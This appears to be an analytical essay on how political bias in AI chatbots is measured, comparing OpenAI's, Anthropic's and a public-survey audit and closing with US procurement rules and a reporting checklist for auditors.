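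Consistency was much weaker than these examples suggest. Osman and colleagues examined 2,000 cases for Gemma 3 12B, and in 1,460 of them at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. The multiple-choice answer, the reply and the comment all matched in only 714 cases, or 49 percent of the 1,460 and 36 percent of the 2,000. The main results exclude posts on which a model contradicted itself, so they describe its stance only on posts where it was consistent.

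The researchers then read 30 of the disagreements closely, checking the output from all three methods in each, for a total of 90 assessments. They found only three mistakes by the judge. In 22 assessments the model had agreed or disagreed weakly, in ten it had missed the post's main point, and in nine it had asked for more context. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from short, ambiguous posts, and the same model might be more consistent on a plain question about rents.

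### When the methods disagree

The three studies only roughly match what *IssueBench* found in longer texts. Votes and reactions to posts both put most models closer to the centre-left than to the right. Perplexity gives the same result for nationalist parties but not for conservative ones. The studies tested mostly different models, and none counted which remedies a model proposed, so they can't validate an audit like that of A and B.

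Perplexity and multiple-choice answers also seem to measure different things. Lerner and Yvon used perplexity and found that instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, hardly affected which parties' texts a model predicted best. They conclude that political fairness stems from the earlier training. But Osman and colleagues found that tuned models were neutral far more often on multiple-choice questions. The neutral share rose from 3 to 22 percent for Gemma 3 12B and from 0 to 11 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Lerner and Yvon's conclusion therefore seems sound for perplexity but unsafe to extend to the stances a chatbot expresses.

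Suppose model A's advice scores well to the left of model B's, but the two models vote alike on motions. Before treating this mismatch as a discovery, the auditor should work out how closely the advice and voting measures could have agreed. Random error limits the correlation between two measures to about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, even two measures of exactly the same thing would be expected to correlate at only 0.65.

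If noise can't explain the gap, the auditor can have people read a sample of the advice to look for coding mistakes. If the coding is accurate, the most likely explanation is that A raises left-wing remedies when it can choose what to mention, but judges a motion much as B does. The newspaper comparisons showed a similar split between salience and position. The audit would still be a valid account of A's advice, but its author shouldn't claim more than that.

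### Is there an agenda to measure?

A deeper objection is that a model has no agenda for any of these methods to find. One reply is that an expressed agenda, by definition, requires no beliefs or intentions. If people who ask about rents in many different ways keep reading more about zoning than about rent caps, that emphasis is real for them whatever its cause. Party positions are also worth measuring even though a party isn't a single mind. Ruedin and Morales consider it impossible to find a party's "true" position because its leaders, members and legislators can contradict one another. On this view, variation between individual answers is no more of a problem than variation between a party's speeches. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that their results reflect the models rather than the prompts, since individual votes changed with the wording but the overall placement did not.

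Sceptics reply that the stability depends on how little the auditor varied. Swapping "support" for "agree" is a small change, whereas describing the asker as a conservative moved models' answers to the right, and naming a party changed their votes on identical motions. Every voter gets the same manifesto, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. An average over conservative and progressive askers might therefore describe an answer that nobody receives, and it would depend on the mix of askers as much as on the model. Osman and colleagues also warn against reading their results as a model's general political allegiance.

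The sceptics are right that no single number describes a model in every setting, but that doesn't make comparisons between models meaningless. It depends on whether the models respond to a change of request in the same way. Here are two possible outcomes for the share of units that propose more public spending:

| Request | A | B, first outcome | B, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 30% | 26% | 26% |
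| Blog post | 38% | 34% | 43% |
| Question from a conservative | 18% | 15% | 22% |

The request matters a great deal in both outcomes. In the first, A proposes more spending than B every time, by 3 or 4 points, so the auditor can make a general claim about how they differ. In the second, A proposes more than B only on the plain question. The sceptics would then be right, and any overall ranking would depend on how many requests of each kind the auditor had included.

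### Three tests that would separate the two views

**Stability across wordings.** The requests need to vary in genre and asker as well as wording. The auditor can split them randomly into two halves and calculate the gap between A and B for each remedy in each half. If the models have general tendencies, a remedy that A favours more than B does in one half should usually show the same gap in the other. If the gaps match only among requests of the same genre, the auditor needs to report a separate result for each genre.

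**Prediction of unseen tasks.** The auditor uses the coded advice to write down forecasts for tasks that the audit hasn't used, such as summarising a housing bill or drafting a council briefing. One forecast might be that A's briefing will give more space to rent caps than B's. These forecasts need a baseline too. If the average of several other models predicts A's briefing as well as A's own earlier advice does, then the task determined the content and the audit revealed nothing particular to A. Lerner and Yvon's link between perplexity and translation is a successful prediction of this type, although it concerns the quality of the work and not its politics.

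One test checks whether a model's advice agrees with its choices. The model advises on high rents in one conversation. In another, with no memory of the first, it has to divide a fixed budget among ten remedies or pick one of five proposals to send to a council. Osman and colleagues ran a loosely related test, comparing multiple-choice answers with written replies. The two matched in 60 percent of the cases where the multiple-choice answers were steady, but the model was choosing a label for a post, which is very different from dividing a budget.

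This last test also needs a control, which is to check how often B's advice predicts A's picks. Suppose the remedy that A stresses most in its advice is also the one it picks in 30 of the 50 problems, when chance would give about 10 with five proposals to choose from. If B's advice predicts A's picks in 29 of the 50, both models are probably just giving the obvious answer to each problem. If B's advice predicts only 15, A's advice carries information about what A will choose, and a reader could reasonably use the audit to anticipate A's behaviour in similar tasks.

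## How published political-bias audits compare with these practices

In October and November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in chatbots, including their own. Earlier that year, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer had asked 10,007 Americans whether the answers of 24 models seemed slanted. All three audits study written answers instead of quiz scores, so they can be compared with manifesto coding step by step.

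### Prompts written from both sides

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from American party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. It wrote five questions on each topic: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one in emotionally charged language from each side. The charged conservative question about the Mexican border begins "Our country is being invaded".

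Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposite political sides, for example one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. The pairs cover 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and reviews of evidence.

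Comparing a model's essays for opposing sides is an advance on manifesto research, which has no equivalent because a party writes for only one side. Its weakness is the assumption that both sides deserve equally strong essays. If the evidence favours one side, an accurate model may write a better-supported essay for that side and receive a lower score for it.

Westwood and colleagues used questions that favour neither side, such as whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of those prompts. Questions like these show what a model writes by default. A pair of one-sided requests shows whether it serves both sides equally well, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

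OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' quiz answers shifted much more when the asker was conservative. These results may be compatible. A model that already leans left can't move much further left on a quiz, but it can still amplify a liberal user's angry language, which OpenAI's rubric penalises.

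The choice of topics affects every average. AI News reports that 20.8 percent of OpenAI's prompts concern government and institutions and 12.9 percent concern the economy and work, so if every prompt has equal weight, the first topic counts about 1.6 times as much as the second. Anthropic weights all its pairs equally but acknowledges that an ideal evaluation might weight topics by their importance in public debate. *IssueBench* took its topics from real conversations, which neither company reports doing.

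### Judging whole answers

All three audits judge whole answers. OpenAI's account of bias gives a good reason to do this, since an answer can be slanted by what it emphasises, excludes or implies even if every fact in it is correct. A coder who sees one sentence at a time can't notice what the answer leaves out. Users also read whole answers, so their overall impression is worth measuring. Judging whole answers also avoids having to divide the text into units.

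OpenAI's grader checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without a valid reason. It then gives the answer one overall score from 0 to 1. OpenAI published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions, so outsiders can't tell how much one-sided coverage counts compared with a refusal.

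Anthropic's grader compares the two answers in a pair and rates the first as better, the second as better, or the two as similarly helpful. Only "similarly helpful" counts as even-handed. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader should compare arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and stories on qualities that include originality and engagement. The grader also rates each answer separately for refusal and for hedging.

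The resulting percentage doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that wrote better answers for the left in 6 percent of pairs would score 94, the same as one that wrote better answers for the right in 6 percent. Anyone who reruns the test can find the direction by counting how often the grader preferred each side.

Neither company's rubric records which policies an answer proposes, so neither test measures salience. Suppose model B writes equally good essays for and against rent caps, but never mentions them when a tenant asks what would help with high rents. Anthropic's grader would rate the two essays even-handed. OpenAI's grader might penalise the answer to the tenant for one-sided coverage, but only if it judged that the answer should have included rent caps.

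### Who graded the answers

In OpenAI's audit, the answers were graded by GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models tested. OpenAI wrote reference answers and used them to check the grader while refining its instructions. It reports no figure for the grader's agreement with people or with another model.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a grader. On a subsample of 250 prompts, Claude agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another 85 percent of the time.

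Because most pairs were even-handed, the 92 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.55. If Claude and GPT-5 each called about 90 percent of pairs even-handed, these figures imply that 14 of every 100 pairs were called uneven by at least one model, and only six by both. Anthropic points out the imbalance and considers human agreement a better benchmark. But that benchmark only shows how often people agree with each other, and Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude agrees with people. Language models used as coders can agree because they make the same mistakes.

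Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5, as graders, differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, or when one side got a clearer and more persuasive answer. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader applied the rubric. For hedging, Anthropic had to lower Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to best match GPT-5's judgements, which suggests that GPT-5 marked hedging in many more answers.

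Claude showed no obvious sign of favouring its own developer, since it scored Google's and xAI's models slightly above both Claude models. Checking the results with a competitor's model was also good practice.

Hall still objects to companies grading themselves, arguing in the essay *AI's Political Architecture* that a model may not detect a bias it shares, that the public is unlikely to trust the results, and that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The last objection is supported by data and is the most damaging, although Anthropic's grader compared the helpfulness of two answers rather than rating their slant. Hall discloses unrelated paid work for Meta, which makes Llama.

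Asking the public avoids self-grading, but the average rating depends on how many raters of each party take part. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans saw a stronger slant. Hall also accepts that an answer can seem neutral and be factually wrong. The researchers did hide the models' names, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). This was a sensible precaution, given how party labels affected manifesto coders.

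### From grades to headline numbers

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the two GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Even the reference answers don't score zero, so readers would need to know their scores to judge how close 0.107 is to the best achievable result.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias. Sampling real traffic connects the test to what people actually read, and outside auditors can't do it. But the percentage is of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are, but it doesn't give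 the rate among political answers.

Anthropic scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Llama 4 at 66. The Claude models refused 3 to 5 percent of requests, and Llama 4 refused 9 percent.

Differences in settings may explain some of these gaps. Anthropic ran Claude with its latest system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It used other companies' system prompts where they were public, and warns that system prompts can appreciably affect the result. The 5-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is therefore between a model with neutrality instructions and one without. Claude's score best describes Claude.ai, where Anthropic says its system prompts apply such instructions to every conversation, but businesses that build on Claude can replace them.

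Chance also affects the scores. If the 1,350 pairs were independent, the 3-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 would be almost four standard errors. But Anthropic apparently got 1,350 pairs by combining each of 150 topics with each of nine tasks, and pairs on the same topic are probably similar. If the within-topic correlation were 0.2, the gap would be a little over two standard errors. Anthropic reports confidence intervals and warns that a new run could move the results somewhat beyond them. It also treats the top four models as similar, which seems right.

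Respondents rated nearly all models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral. The study's 180,126 judgements, about 18 per person, make the average impression of these answers fairly precise, but adding respondents would not make the 30 questions more representative of politics in general. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers say they set out to assess how users perceive a model's default slant, not what motivates its developer.

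None of these published results uses a human-coded sample to correct a machine grader's errors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Westwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics with five slants | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics | Questions on 30 topics |
| Source of topics | Party platforms and cultural issues | Common subjects of US political debate | Prominent US issues, with some prompts from respondents |
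| Unit judged | Whole answer | Pair of whole answers | Whole answers, compared side by side |
| Rubric | Five faults | Even-handedness, opposing perspectives, refusals | Perceived partisan slant |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10,007 Americans |
| Agreement | Not disclosed | 92% with GPT-5 (kappa 0.55); agreement with people not disclosed | Ratings compared by respondents' party |
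| Aggregation | Score from 0 to 1; weights of the faults not disclosed | Percentage of pairs, all weighted equally | Average rating |
| Main result | GPT-5 models about 30% less biased than earlier ones | 66% to 97% even-handed | Nearly all models seen as left-leaning |
| Margin of error | None stated with the scores | Confidence intervals | Company averages tested against neutral |
| Released | Sample prompts and simplified instructions; full set not disclosed | All prompts and grader instructions | Data, paper and dashboard |
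| Revisions | Not disclosed | Version number and correction log | Repeated in late summer 2025 |

### The tests in 2026

A developer that has automated a test like this can run it on every new model, and so can outsiders if the files are public, as Anthropic's are. Outsiders can also collect several answers to each prompt and measure how much the score varies, which neither company reports in detail.

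Anthropic has reported on political bias for each of its models since February 2025. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September, has separate sections on political even-handedness and election integrity. In July, Anthropic added a test of election integrity in longer conversations to the card for Claude Opus 5, and it reports fewer failed and borderline responses for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8. The 2025 even-handedness test covered only single replies to short prompts.

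The summaries of these cards often compare a model with its predecessor. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as generally matching or beating Opus 4.7 on a group of measures that includes bias and integrity, and Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8. A series of such comparisons can hide a slow change. If each of five models scored 1 point below its predecessor, a developer could fairly call each result comparable to the last, even though the score fell by 5 points in total. Publishing all the scores on one scale, and regrading an anchor set whenever the grader changes, would reveal the decline.

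Published revisions matter because a correction can change how models rank. Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 28 percent of responses, then corrected the figure to 35 percent eleven days later. That moved the model from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just above them. Anthropic's correction log includes both numbers but not the cause of the error.

Westwood and colleagues' results changed as well. In their first study, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left-leaning slant and xAI's the second strongest. In the run from late summer 2025, raters perceived xAI's Grok as furthest left. The first ranking averaged all of a company's models and the second compared individual major models, so the two rankings don't show that Grok moved. Including some of the old answers in the new survey would have helped separate a change in the models from a change in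 the raters.

Different tests can also give the same models very different results. The Decoder describes a Washington Post investigation of six chatbots in which GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives 93 percent of the time. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the same two models had nearly equal scores, and both volunteered opposing views only 37 percent of the time when a user asked for one side. The Post asked political questions rather than requesting one side. Gemini may well give both sides by default and only one when a user requests it, which is arguably what users want.

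### What the US government asks for

Developers have political reasons to publish such tests. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's release in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump had signed an order requiring language models bought by the federal government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In the White House budget office memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to put both principles into new contracts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

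The memo requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary card about the model, system or data, user guidance, and a way to report bad outputs. Bias tests aren't part of this minimum, but an agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the results and methods of bias evaluations. Vought gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example.

In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a stricter contract clause in a letter. Contractors must run documented tests for ideological bias, with prompt pairs "where feasible", check every year that the system still complies, and give the government summary results on request. If a contractor fails to correct a serious breach, the department can withhold payment. The clause doesn't apply to the contracts under which companies and universities manage the department's laboratories.

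The clause leaves most of the measurement unspecified. It sets no number of prompts, level of agreement or pass mark, and the public may never see the summaries. But its definition of neutrality is easier to test than one in the memo, where Vought tells developers not to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements. An auditor can't establish intentions from outputs, but the department's clause also covers default behaviour, which must not systematically favour any party, ideology or viewpoint.

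That rule does not cover answers to users who explicitly request a particular perspective. Many of Anthropic's pairs are such requests, for example "argue that…", so a high even-handedness score would be only partial evidence of compliance. A contractor would also need to test the model with plain questions like those Westwood and colleagues used.

### A reporting checklist

For each item, an outside reader can mark an audit as "reported", "partly reported" or "not disclosed".

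1. Which outputs do the conclusions cover, including the countries, languages, dates and kinds of request?
2. Are all the prompts available, with the source of the topics and the number of prompts on each?
3. Which exact model version, system prompt and reasoning setting did the auditor use, and did every model get the same treatment?
4. How many answers did the auditor draw for each prompt, and can others download them?
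5. What received a grade: a sentence, a remedy, an answer or a pair? If the auditor divided the answers, how well did two people agree on the cuts?
6. Is the complete rubric public, with its rules for refusals, caveats and quoted opinions?
7. Who or what graded the answers, did the grader know which model wrote them, and does the grader come from a developer whose models are in the audit?
8. How often did the grader agree with people on the same answers, for each category and each audited model, after correction for chance?
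9. Which side did any imbalance favour, and which policies did each model propose, criticise or never mention?
10. What formula, weights, thresholds and denominator produced the headline number?
11. Does the margin of error allow for related prompts, variation between runs and grading mistakes?
12. Does the order of the models stay the same with another grader, another wording and a different asker?
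13. What evidence apart from the grades supports the result, such as a planted slant that the test detected or a correct forecast about a new task?
14. Is there a dated log of changes to the prompts, rubric and grader, and did the auditor regrade old answers after each change?
15. Who paid for the audit, and does anyone involved earn money from a developer whose models it covers?
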